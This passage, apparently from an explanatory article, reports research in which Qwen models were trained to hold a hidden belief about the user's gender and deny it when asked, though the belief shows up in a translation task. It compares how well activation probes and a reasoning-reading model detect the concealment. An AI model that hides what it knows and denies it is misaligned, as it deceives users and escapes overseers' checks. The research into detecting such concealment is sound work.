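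To get around this, they trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers looked for the belief in that reasoning. One version had learned that its user is female. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, but when asked to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente".

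This kind of evidence is the hardest for the role-play view to explain. The model relies on a fact in one task but denies it in another, and the denial is the part that looks like an act. A defender of the view could still answer that training created a character who believes the fact and hides it. The two sides would then agree about everything the model does and disagree only about whether to call the character's belief the model's own.

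Existing detectors mostly missed these hidden beliefs. Two earlier detectors, an activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities, fell to balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe that reads activations after a follow-up question about lying reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The activation probes had learned to detect deception rather than truth. A truth direction might therefore do better, but nobody appears to have tested one on these models.
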